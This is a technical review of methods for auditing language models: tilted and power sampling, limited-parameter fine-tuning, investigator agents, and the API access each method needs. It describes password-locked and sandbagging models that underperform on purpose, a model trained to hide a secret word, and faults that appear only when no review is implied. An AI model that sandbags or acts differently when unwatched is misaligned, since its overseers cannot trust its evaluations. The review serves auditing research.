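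Measuring how much a model has to learn is one way to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure in bits, which adds up how surprising each training example is just before the model trains on it, then subtracts how surprising the same examples are to the finished model. The difference is the information that training moved into the weights. *Bits That Count* applies the measure and finds that a few bits from a single example can elicit much of a model's best performance when the ability already exists.

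Fine-tuning can also elicit abilities by changing few parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained only a randomly chosen subset of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The result also depends on the model's starting ability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 brought out substantial reasoning ability in a 32-billion-parameter model, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

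These results concern abilities, such as solving mathematics problems, that a few examples could hardly teach from scratch. But any chat model can already produce a behaviour such as mentioning goblins, so fast learning alone does not show that the model was already inclined to produce it.

### Sharpened sampling against reinforcement learning

Reasoning tests allow a direct comparison, because researchers can apply both sampling and training to the same base model (a model before chat or reasoning training). *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) draws replies from the power distribution, proportional to p(y)^α. This distribution is the optimum of reinforcement learning with ln p(y) as the reward and a KL penalty of weight λ = 1/(α − 1). The method needs no judge or demonstrations, because it favours replies to which the model already assigns high probability.

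Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, which gives a different result from the power distribution. Suppose 40% of a model's replies begin with "Yes" and always continue in the same way, while 60% begin with "Well" and split evenly between two endings. With α = 4, the power distribution begins 61% of replies with "Yes", because that opening leads to the most likely reply. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 0.25 begins 16% of replies with "Yes", because it sharpens the probabilities of the openings without accounting for what follows.

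Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with a Markov chain that revises replies, the same kind that Dorman and colleagues used. On one mathematics test, their method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues later applied the method to newer models and harder problems. The first three rows of the table come from Karan and Du, and the other three come from Zhang and colleagues. MATH500 and AIME contain competition mathematics, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

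| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature or greedy | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
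| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

In the first row, a lower temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained. The 60-point lead over reinforcement learning on Phi-3.5-mini is also weak evidence about training in general, because the reinforcement-learning model was trained on mathematics and scored below the base model on programming. On AIME, power sampling was no better than greedy decoding overall, while reinforcement learning roughly doubled the accuracy of ordinary sampling. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME replies that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

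Later methods are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates many replies in parallel and is 7 to 40 times faster than the Markov chain at comparable accuracy. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) approximates the distribution token by token, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on points where the model is uncertain. All three still aim to sample from the power distribution, so they would close the gap on AIME only if poor sampling had caused it.

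Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the trained model's look-ahead a sampler needs. They ran the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B side by side on 120 AIME problems. When the two models' most probable tokens differed, they used the trained model's. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, by itself raised accuracy to 13.2%.

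Tilting a small number of tokens can therefore reproduce most of what training achieved, provided that the right tokens are known in advance. Here that information came from the other model, which had already been trained. When Zhang and colleagues instead used a learned predictor of where the two models would differ, and applied power sampling only there, accuracy stayed at 9.8%.

Power sampling also poses a problem for auditors of rare behaviours because its reward favours likely replies. It can bring out an ability that ordinary sampling obscures, but it will usually make an unlikely failure even less likely.

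### Password-locked models

Testing elicitation against deliberate concealment requires models with verifiable hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by training without the password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and multiple-choice questions, and most of the models had 7 billion parameters.

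On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less, however many there were. This is a problem for auditors who suspect that a model can do something no available person or model can demonstrate.

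Without demonstrations, success depended on how often the locked model got an answer right by chance. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked poorly on mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct solution because the model it imitated was so weak.

Fine-tuning had created these locks, so it may also have been unusually good at removing them. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock in place. Fine-tuning still unlocked them, but it needed two to four times as many examples. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues later compared elicitation methods on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) and found that fine-tuning worked best. Prefills and worked examples in the prompt were moderately effective, while steering the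 activations was not.

### The sandbagging games

Recovering a hidden ability is easier when the auditor knows it exists. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors who lacked this knowledge. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (underperformed on purpose) unless the input contained a password, and a blue team had to work out which ones. The red team also gave some models distracting habits, such as using double negatives, to make harmless models look suspicious.

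In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, change prompts and inspect activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, the sandbagger Oak. It suspected all three harmless models and declared that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only one fit for deployment. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but was no longer confident about Oak, so it finished with two of the five right.

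Cedar is the hardest case for an auditor with only next-token access. The red team trained it to match a weaker model's full next-token probabilities, not just its output text, so reading Cedar's probabilities would mostly show the weaker model's predictions. Tilted sampling can only increase a difference that is already present, and the blue team's prompts improved Cedar less than they improved some harmless models. Tilted sampling would therefore probably fail on Cedar, but the blue team did not try it.

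Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored both sandbaggers' hidden performance, although for Oak this became clear only in tests after the game. Training on other tasks exposed Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not Oak, which underperformed only on one set of cybersecurity tasks. Training the models not to refuse had no effect on either.

The same training also improved harmless models, including one that gained 10 points on a science test although it had hidden nothing. The blue team trained for many passes over the demonstration and kept the pass with the best test score, which would exaggerate gains for every model. In noughts and crosses, the training plainly taught the models to win. Most reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves in the demonstration.

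Oak shows how hard it is to distinguish hidden ability from ability taught by fine-tuning. Its password raised its score by 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 35. At least 13 points of that gain were hidden ability. Fine-tuning may have taught the rest, or it may have brought out ability that the password did not. An auditor without the password would see only the 35-point gain.

### A suppressed word

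Training can also suppress a particular answer without removing the knowledge behind it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo. Each model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. The researchers used prefills such as "My secret is:" and had a second model guess the secret from the continuation.

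In two other settings, where the secrets were the user's gender and an encoded instruction, prefill-based attacks led to the right answer more than 90% of the time. The attacks worked much less well on Taboo, because training had strongly suppressed the token for the English word. The prefill began a sentence that would reveal the secret, but the model then completed it with something else. A judge that checked only whether the model had revealed a secret could have counted the wrong word as a success.

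LogitTilt would probably fail here for the same reason. If "gold" is very unlikely both in the real conversation and under the prompt, multiplying the two probabilities makes it even less likely, and the naturalness floor may remove it. Cywiński and colleagues got notably better results by asking for the word in another language, which avoids the suppressed token. An auditor who also had the original Gemma could run both versions on the hints and look for the words whose logits fell most during training.

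Fine-tuning is also difficult to use on such secrets because the auditor cannot write a correct demonstration without knowing the word, and a demonstration with a guessed word would teach the model to say the guess. Training the model to reveal other secrets that the auditor knows might work, but Cywiński and colleagues did not test any further training.

### Testing whether a behaviour was already there

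*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao et al., November 2026) uses learning speed as evidence about a model's existing behaviour. The method trains a copy of the model on blatant examples of a behaviour but updates only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. If the copy picks up the behaviour much more readily than a comparable model does, the original probably had it already. The fraction has to be intermediate, because neither model learns anything if too few parameters are trained and both learn the behaviour if all of them are.

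The cleanest test used five pairs of Qwen3-8B models. One model in each pair had a hidden fault, such as failing to mention an obvious danger, that appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the replies. The other was trained on the same prompts but always answered properly. Five kinds of prefill and five prompts that cast the model as another character failed to distinguish the faulty models from their partners. After 100 training steps on 5% of the parameters, each faulty model showed its fault more strongly than its partner. The auditor's 450 examples did not include the triggering prompt.

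The examples need not match the fault exactly. Kane and colleagues distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B using examples that were only related to the trained behaviours. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, they used replies that dismissed a developer's internal safety checks. An auditor who had noticed goblins might therefore also detect a model's fondness for raccoons. The seven models were favourable cases, however, because they had been chosen partly for showing their behaviours clearly before the test.

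Two tests used behaviours that nobody had planted. In an earlier large-scale prompt search, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes said it had run code when it had not, but no prompt made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable parameters updated, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for inventing code runs and 0% for each of the other two behaviours. Safety training probably makes those two harder to learn, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether the gap comes from that difficulty or from the model's prior habits. The test on Gemma 3 27B used milder behaviours as controls. The model needed fewer updated parameters to learn to express distress, which it is known to do in long conversations, than to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds.

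The method does not reveal what triggers a behaviour, and its rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown. It also needs a suitable comparison, either a similar model without the behaviour or another behaviour of equal difficulty. A developer testing its newest model may have neither.

### Training the investigator instead

An auditor can also train a separate model to write prompts and leave the target model unchanged. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained such an investigator in three stages. They first trained it to predict which prompt had produced a given reply. They then trained it on pairs of its own prompts to favour the one that made the desired reply more probable. Finally, they trained it again with a penalty for strategies it had already found.

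The mathematics is the same as for the target model, with prompts in place of replies. If the reward is ln p(y | x) and λ is 1, the best investigator writes each prompt x with probability proportional to p(x) × p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the prompt was x, given that the reply was y. Next-token access is enough to calculate the reward, which requires only the target model's probability for the reply.

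On a set of harmful requests, the investigator succeeded every time against Llama-3.1 8B and 98% of the time against Llama-3.3 70B. But a successful prompt may simply ask for the behaviour. To get the words "over the lazy dog", for example, an investigator can write "The quick brown fox jumps" or ask the model to repeat the phrase. Without the final stage, it often settled on asking for repetition. Each reply is the target model's own response to the prompt, but an auditor still has to check whether the prompt just requests the behaviour and whether any user would write it.

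In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) optimise prompts without training an investigator or calculating gradients through the target model. They sample long texts from the model once, infer from the token frequencies what kinds of text it tends to produce, and use those samples to estimate which changes to a prompt would help. The same samples can be reused for any number of behaviours. So far, the method has worked only on small models trained on artificial sequences with simple statistics, where it had mixed results against a gradient-based search. There is no evidence yet that token counts would describe a chat model's behaviour well enough for the method to work.

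### Cost, long tasks and side effects

LogitTilt needs only a new prompt and prefill for each new behaviour, whereas fine-tuning needs examples and a training run. However, LogitTilt doubles the model runs for every rollout, while sampling from a fine-tuned model requires no extra runs. In the toy tests by Kane and colleagues, training one pair of models at eight parameter fractions, with three runs each, would take about 14 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Fine-tuning becomes more attractive when the auditor wants many thousands of rollouts of the same behaviour, for example to test a monitor.

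The source of the training examples affects how useful those rollouts are. A model's own rare failures make faithful examples, but finding them took most of the compute in Xun and colleagues' tests. Examples written by another model are easier to get, but the fine-tuned copy will tend to fail in the other model's style.

Trained behaviour also lasts through long tasks more easily, because the changed weights affect every token. A fine-tuned copy can run in the usual agent software, and Oak's improvement came on cybersecurity tasks that required tool use. A tilted sampler has to intervene throughout the task, including inside tool calls, and add each tool's output to both contexts. The published LogitTilt audits are chats of up to three exchanges. Token-by-token steering can last longer. The mixed sampler of Zhang and colleagues averaged more than 6,000 tokens per answer, although a trained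 model guided it.

Fine-tuning can carry a behaviour into a long task, but it also changes the model in other ways. In the sandbagging games, training a harmless model on one programming transcript raised its score on a separate reasoning test by 10 points. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's output. The trained Qwen3-4B's 16 answers to an AIME problem had only about three distinct openings, whereas nearly all of the base model's openings differed. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of problems and the mixed sampler solved 67.5%. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a trained copy keeps the original mix of failures. Tilting also distorts the output, but it does not change the original model, so the distortion ends when the sampler stops.

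An auditor can score either method's replies under the original model, but fine-tuning also requires the weights or an interface that allows training.

### Choosing a method

Tilting is better than fine-tuning for finding out whether the released model might write something in an ordinary conversation. Tilted output stays close enough to the original model's that an auditor can check it with plain samples or reweighting, and any finding concerns the model people will use. Fine-tuning on goblin stories would make a model write about goblins, but it wouldn't show whether the released model might do so. A fine-tuned copy is useful for estimating rates only if the auditor treats it as a proposal distribution and reweights its samples.

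Fine-tuning is the stronger test of whether a model is hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify sandbagging models from their gains after training, but they still recommend that developers train on the test task to remove possible sandbagging. For a decision about dangerous abilities, the score after training may matter more than whether the model had been hiding anything. The same applies if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model. A dangerous ability that appears after training on one demonstration is therefore a risk of the release, whether the demonstration revealed the ability or taught it.

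Limited-parameter fine-tuning suits an auditor who suspects a particular behaviour, cannot find a prompt that triggers it, and has a good comparison model. Every form of fine-tuning discussed here needs examples or a reward, so comparing the logits of two checkpoints is a better starting point for finding a fault that nobody has described.

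## The access each method needs, and who has it

The choice between tilting, amplification and fine-tuning often depends on what the target model's owner permits. Researchers tend to describe access in one word, but they use the words differently. Skapars and Manino use "black-box" for G-PAIR, which needs only finished messages and their scores. Brzozowski and colleagues call access to token probabilities grey-box, a level below white-box access to the weights. Other papers use "black-box" for any method that doesn't look inside the model, even one that reads a probability for every token. An auditor who asks a company for black-box access could therefore get either a chat window or all the access LogitTilt needs.

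### Nine permissions

A request is clearer if it lists the permissions separately:

1. Sampled text: the auditor sends messages and receives replies.
2. Top-token probabilities: the service also returns the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position.
3. The full distribution: the service returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Scoring: the auditor supplies a finished text and receives the model's probability for each of its tokens.
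5. Continuation: the auditor supplies the start of a reply and the model extends it.
6. The system prompt: the auditor can write the instructions at the start of the context.
7. Raw text: the auditor can run the model without the chat template.
8. A second checkpoint: the auditor can also query another version of the model with the same tokenizer (the rules that divide text into tokens).
9. Visible reasoning: the auditor can read whatever the model writes before its answer.

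Some permissions can replace others. With full distributions and continuation, an auditor can score any reply by submitting it one token at a time. Scoring is a poor replacement for the full distribution, though, because the auditor would have to score 100,000 alternatives at every position.

The table shows what each method needs beyond sampled text, assuming that the auditor runs the sampler outside the service.

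| Method | Probabilities | Scoring | Continuation | System prompt | Raw text | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | None | No | No | No | No | No |
| LogitTilt | Full | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Logit difference amplification | Full, both versions | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Contrastive Decoding Diffing | Full, both versions | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diff Mining | Full, both versions | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
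| Importance sampling | Sampled tokens only | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| ALE | Full, both versions | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | None | No | No | No | No | No |

Fine-tuning also needs the weights or a training interface. The row for importance sampling assumes that the proposal is simply the target model under a different system prompt. The version Angell and colleagues tested also edits activations. LogitTilt needs continuation even without its prefill, because both contexts must include the tokens already drawn.

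The table leaves out visible reasoning, which every method that uses probabilities needs if the target model reasons before it answers. The probability of a reply y is then a sum over all the reasoning texts r that could precede it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r).

If the service hides r, any probabilities it returns are conditional on the one reasoning text the model happened to write. Suppose the model's reasoning uses a goblin metaphor once in 1,000 times, and 90% of the replies that follow begin with "Goblins". In those cases the auditor would see a probability of 90% for an opening that appears in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies overall. Steering has a similar problem, because the auditor can tilt only the reply, after the reasoning has largely fixed its content.

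### What a list of 20 tokens leaves out

According to *Create a model response*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, a developer can request probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and the service sometimes returns fewer. A full list of 20 always includes any token with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%, because if 20 other tokens were at least as likely, the probabilities would add up to more than 1. A less likely token appears only if fewer than 20 others rank above it.

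An auditor cannot amplify a token that is missing from the list. In the earlier example, training had raised a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, and amplification at α = 3 raised it to about 50%. If 20 other tokens have probabilities above 0.1%, the auditor never learns this token's probability, so no value of α will make it appear.

Methods that compare two distributions need a token's probability to appear in both lists the service returns. Brzozowski and colleagues say that Contrastive Decoding Diffing does not apply where a service exposes only the top few probabilities. However, the fine-tuned model's list is sometimes long enough to include every token the method considers. The method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as that model's most likely token, so if the most likely token has a probability of at least 35%, no more than 20 tokens can qualify.

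The list from the original model is a bigger problem. The tokens that training promoted most often had very low probabilities in the original model, so they will be missing from its list. Suppose a missing token has a probability of 10% after training, and the 20th token on the original model's list has 0.5%. The auditor knows that training made the missing token at least 20 times as likely, but the true figure could be 20,000. For LogitTilt, the list from the real conversation is more likely to lack the tokens that matter, because the behaviour is rare there.

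Sampling only from the list also excludes most ordinary replies. If the 20 tokens hold 99% of the probability at every step, about 92% of 250-token replies contain at least one token from outside the list. An auditor can avoid this by tilting the probabilities of the listed tokens while keeping their total fixed, and leaving all other tokens at their original probability. Unlisted tokens then have the same probability under the proposal and the target model, so they do not affect the importance weights. This keeps every reply possible, but it does not make unlisted tokens more likely.

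Even a short list can help measure how often a particular word appears. The average number of times "goblin" appears per reply equals the sum of its probabilities at each position, averaged over replies. Suppose "goblin" is on the list at 20 positions in 1,000 ordinary replies, with an average probability of 0.5%. These probabilities sum to 0.1, which suggests about one mention per 10,000 replies. Counting mentions in the same 1,000 replies would have had only about a 10% chance of finding one. The estimate will usually be too low, because it omits positions where the word is not on the list, and 1,000 replies may not include the unusual openings that lead to most mentions.

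### The cost of mixing from outside

Skapars and Manino ran LogitTilt on 100 scenarios per behaviour, with three replies per conversation and five rounds, which makes 1,500 replies per behaviour. They capped each reply at 250 tokens, so an audit can generate up to 375,000 tokens. LogitTilt reads two distributions per token, or up to 750,000 in total.

This is manageable when the sampler runs next to the model, because the computer can keep its earlier calculations for both contexts in memory and process only the newest token at each step. Skapars and Manino used a workstation with two 48-gigabyte graphics processors, one for the target model and one for the auditor model. A best-of-N run with eight rounds took about 50 minutes, and they allotted LogitTilt about the same time. All the experiments in their paper, including tuning, took roughly 450 processor-hours.

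Over a network, each distribution requires a separate request. If a request takes half a second and the auditor queries the two contexts at the same time, running one conversation at a time would take up to 52 hours. Running all 100 scenarios in parallel would cut this to about half an hour, but the service would have to answer 24,000 requests a minute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the full distributions would total about 150 gigabytes. The service could send much less by leaving out tokens below LogitTilt's naturalness floor.

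A service's rules can add to the cost. OpenAI does not accept an output limit below 16 tokens, so an auditor who wants only the next token might pay for 16 on each query, for a total of up to 12 million generated tokens over the whole audit.

Tuning can require more next-token distributions than the audit. Testing eight tilt strengths on the 15 tuning scenarios, with five rounds each, would take up to 900,000 additional distributions for each combination of model and behaviour. Skapars and Manino stopped early when a strength made the text too implausible, so many combinations needed fewer.

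LogitTilt is impractical on a service that returns only text. An auditor could try to estimate each next-token distribution by requesting the next token many times. Measuring a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 draws, so the audit would need up to 7.5 billion requests. Even then, the auditor would rarely see tokens near the floor probability of 1 in 10,000. Best-of-N and G-PAIR still work with text alone.

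### What commercial services return

OpenAI offers its list of 20 tokens only when the model does not reason. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out the options for token probabilities, temperature and nucleus sampling unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so ordinary customers cannot get token probabilities for those two. Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so an auditor who turns reasoning off to read its probabilities is testing a configuration other than the default.

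To steer these models from outside, an auditor would also need them to continue an unfinished reply. OpenAI lets developers write the system message and include assistant messages in the input, but it treats the assistant messages as output from earlier exchanges, not as a reply to continue. It returns the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, which developers can pass back in later turns but cannot read.

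Anthropic's public interface gives auditors less access. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the request for token probabilities among the fields the service ignores. According to the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request to either model that includes a prefill returns an error. Developers can put instructions in the system prompt instead, but they must omit the temperature, nucleus and top-k settings and cannot turn off the models' reasoning.

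Through the OpenAI-compatible route, models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any temperature below 1 and any nucleus setting other than the default of 0.99. An auditor with Claude's full distributions would have to apply the 0.99 nucleus setting to match what users of this route see.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two models that never return their raw reasoning, only a summary or an empty field. With the later Fable 5.2, developers also cannot move the hidden reasoning between contexts. If a developer changes the system prompt during a conversation and then sends back the earlier reasoning, Anthropic rejects the request by default. The developer can choose to have the reasoning dropped instead, but the model then continues without it. LogitTilt needs the same partial output under two system prompts, so this rule would block it even if Anthropic returned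 probabilities and allowed prefills.

Special access to a model does not necessarily include these permissions. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, for example through its Cyber Verification Program, but those organisations face the same restrictions on prefills, sampling settings and reasoning as customers of Fable 5.2.

The evidence on Google is weaker. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked which OpenAI features worked with Gemini, and someone replied that token probabilities did not yet. The thread is undated and concerns only the layer that accepts OpenAI-style requests, so Google's own interface may differ.

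The two-checkpoint methods and fine-tuning are also unavailable for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one version of the model and marks fine-tuning as unsupported. When a company sells several releases of a model, customers can compare the releases' replies, but they cannot amplify the differences without token probabilities.

Published research on extracting information about closed models through their interfaces led providers to restrict the probabilities they return.

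### Open weights

Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware has most of the nine permissions. With software such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, an auditor can run the model on their own machine, read the logits, change them before sampling and leave out the chat template. Brzozowski and colleagues say their method works with any pair of models compatible with Hugging Face's software, without changes to either model. LogitTilt is also available in Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Auditors who use Inspect don't have to write the sampler, but they still need a model that supplies full distributions.

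Memory becomes the main limit for larger models. LogitTilt can use one copy of the weights for both contexts, while amplification usually needs two. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes and a pair takes 280, nearly six times the capacity of one of the processors that Skapars and Manino used. If the fine-tune is a small set of added weights, both versions can share the original model's weights, so amplification needs little extra memory.

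Diff Mining needs much less computation than LogitTilt. It compares the two models' distributions at 30,000 positions (1,000 web pages of 30 tokens each). One run over a page produces all 30 distributions, so the comparison takes 2,000 short runs, 1,000 per model. An outside service could support this with a scoring function that returned the full distribution at every position. If the service returned only the distribution for the next token, the auditor would need 60,000 requests.

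An auditor with open weights may still lack a useful second checkpoint for comparison. Some developers release the model from before chat training and the finished model, but not the versions in between. Comparing these two shows the combined effect of every training stage between them, so a goblin habit from one stage could be hard to pick out. Comparing with an unrelated model is harder still, since its tokenizer will usually differ. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Diff Mining might work across tokenizers if the auditor first matched up the two vocabularies, but they have not tested this.

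### Developers and outside evaluators

A developer has all nine permissions for its own models. Skapars and Manino designed their method for developers auditing their own models, so they consider its need for token distributions a mild constraint. Many of the models people audit also have open weights. Reichherzer and colleagues likewise say that the access ALE requires is available in audits by developers and in audits of open-weight models.

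Developers are also the only auditors who can choose their checkpoints freely. OpenAI could compare the versions of a model from just before and just after the personality training that spread the habit of mentioning goblins. Anyone else would need OpenAI to share both versions or run the comparison for them.

An outside evaluator of a closed model depends on what the developer agrees to provide. An agreement that promises only "access to the model" is too vague. Even a promise of token probabilities could mean only the 20 most likely tokens at each position in the visible reply, which would not support LogitTilt, ALE or Contrastive Decoding Diffing. The evaluator also needs to know which sampling settings apply and whether the probabilities cover the model's reasoning.

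Safety classifiers can also affect the results. Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable 5.2 that can block a request. A system prompt that asks for a harmful behaviour, as LogitTilt's does, could trigger one before the model produces a distribution. An evaluator who wants to study the model itself would need a version without the classifiers, and would then have to test separately how many of the failures they stop.

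A developer could run the sampler for an evaluator, who could then use the methods without receiving any distributions. The evaluator would submit the real conversation, the prompted context and a value of β, and the developer would return a finished reply and its log-probability under the unmodified model. The LogitTilt audit would take 1,500 requests this way instead of 750,000. For amplification, the evaluator would name two checkpoints and a value of α, without holding either checkpoint.

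The evaluator would have to trust the developer's implementation to some extent. Setting β to 0 should produce the same mix of replies as the ordinary service, which the evaluator could test with common behaviours. The evaluator could also test the same software with an open-weight model and reproduce those results independently. Neither test would reveal a developer who deliberately treated the audited model differently.

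### Wider access and misuse

Skapars and Manino acknowledge that a method for eliciting harmful replies could also help people who want such replies. They argue that the added risk is small because nobody can run the method on closed services that return only text, and people with open weights already have simpler ways to get harmful output, such as fine-tuning or removing the model's refusal direction.

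Their results support the argument about open weights. The behaviour prompt alone worked about as reliably as LogitTilt on Qwen3.5-4B, so someone who only wants the harmful text does not need the tilt.

The argument about closed services justifies publishing the method only while those services stay closed. It would fail if a provider gave every customer full next-token distributions and continuation so that more people could audit its models. Customers could then use the method to steer a stronger model, for which the simpler routes are unavailable because customers cannot edit its weights.

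Providers have other reasons to withhold probabilities. Full distributions make a model easier to copy. In the sandbagging games, for example, the red team trained Cedar to match another model's next-token probabilities. Access to two checkpoints can also expose training data. Brzozowski and colleagues recovered exact drug names, vote counts and physical measurements from their fine-tuned models. Those facts were invented, but the same method could expose confidential records that a company had used for fine-tuning.

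These risks grow with the number of people who have access, and an audit needs only a few. This favours giving broad permissions to identified evaluators rather than to all customers. However, other researchers then cannot repeat the work, and the developer usually chooses the evaluators.

Wider access to scoring alone would reduce that disadvantage. Any researcher could check how probable a published transcript is under the model, but could not steer the model's replies token by token. Scoring would still carry some risk, because Li and colleagues trained investigator agents to write prompts that elicit a given reply, using the target model's probability for that reply as the reward.
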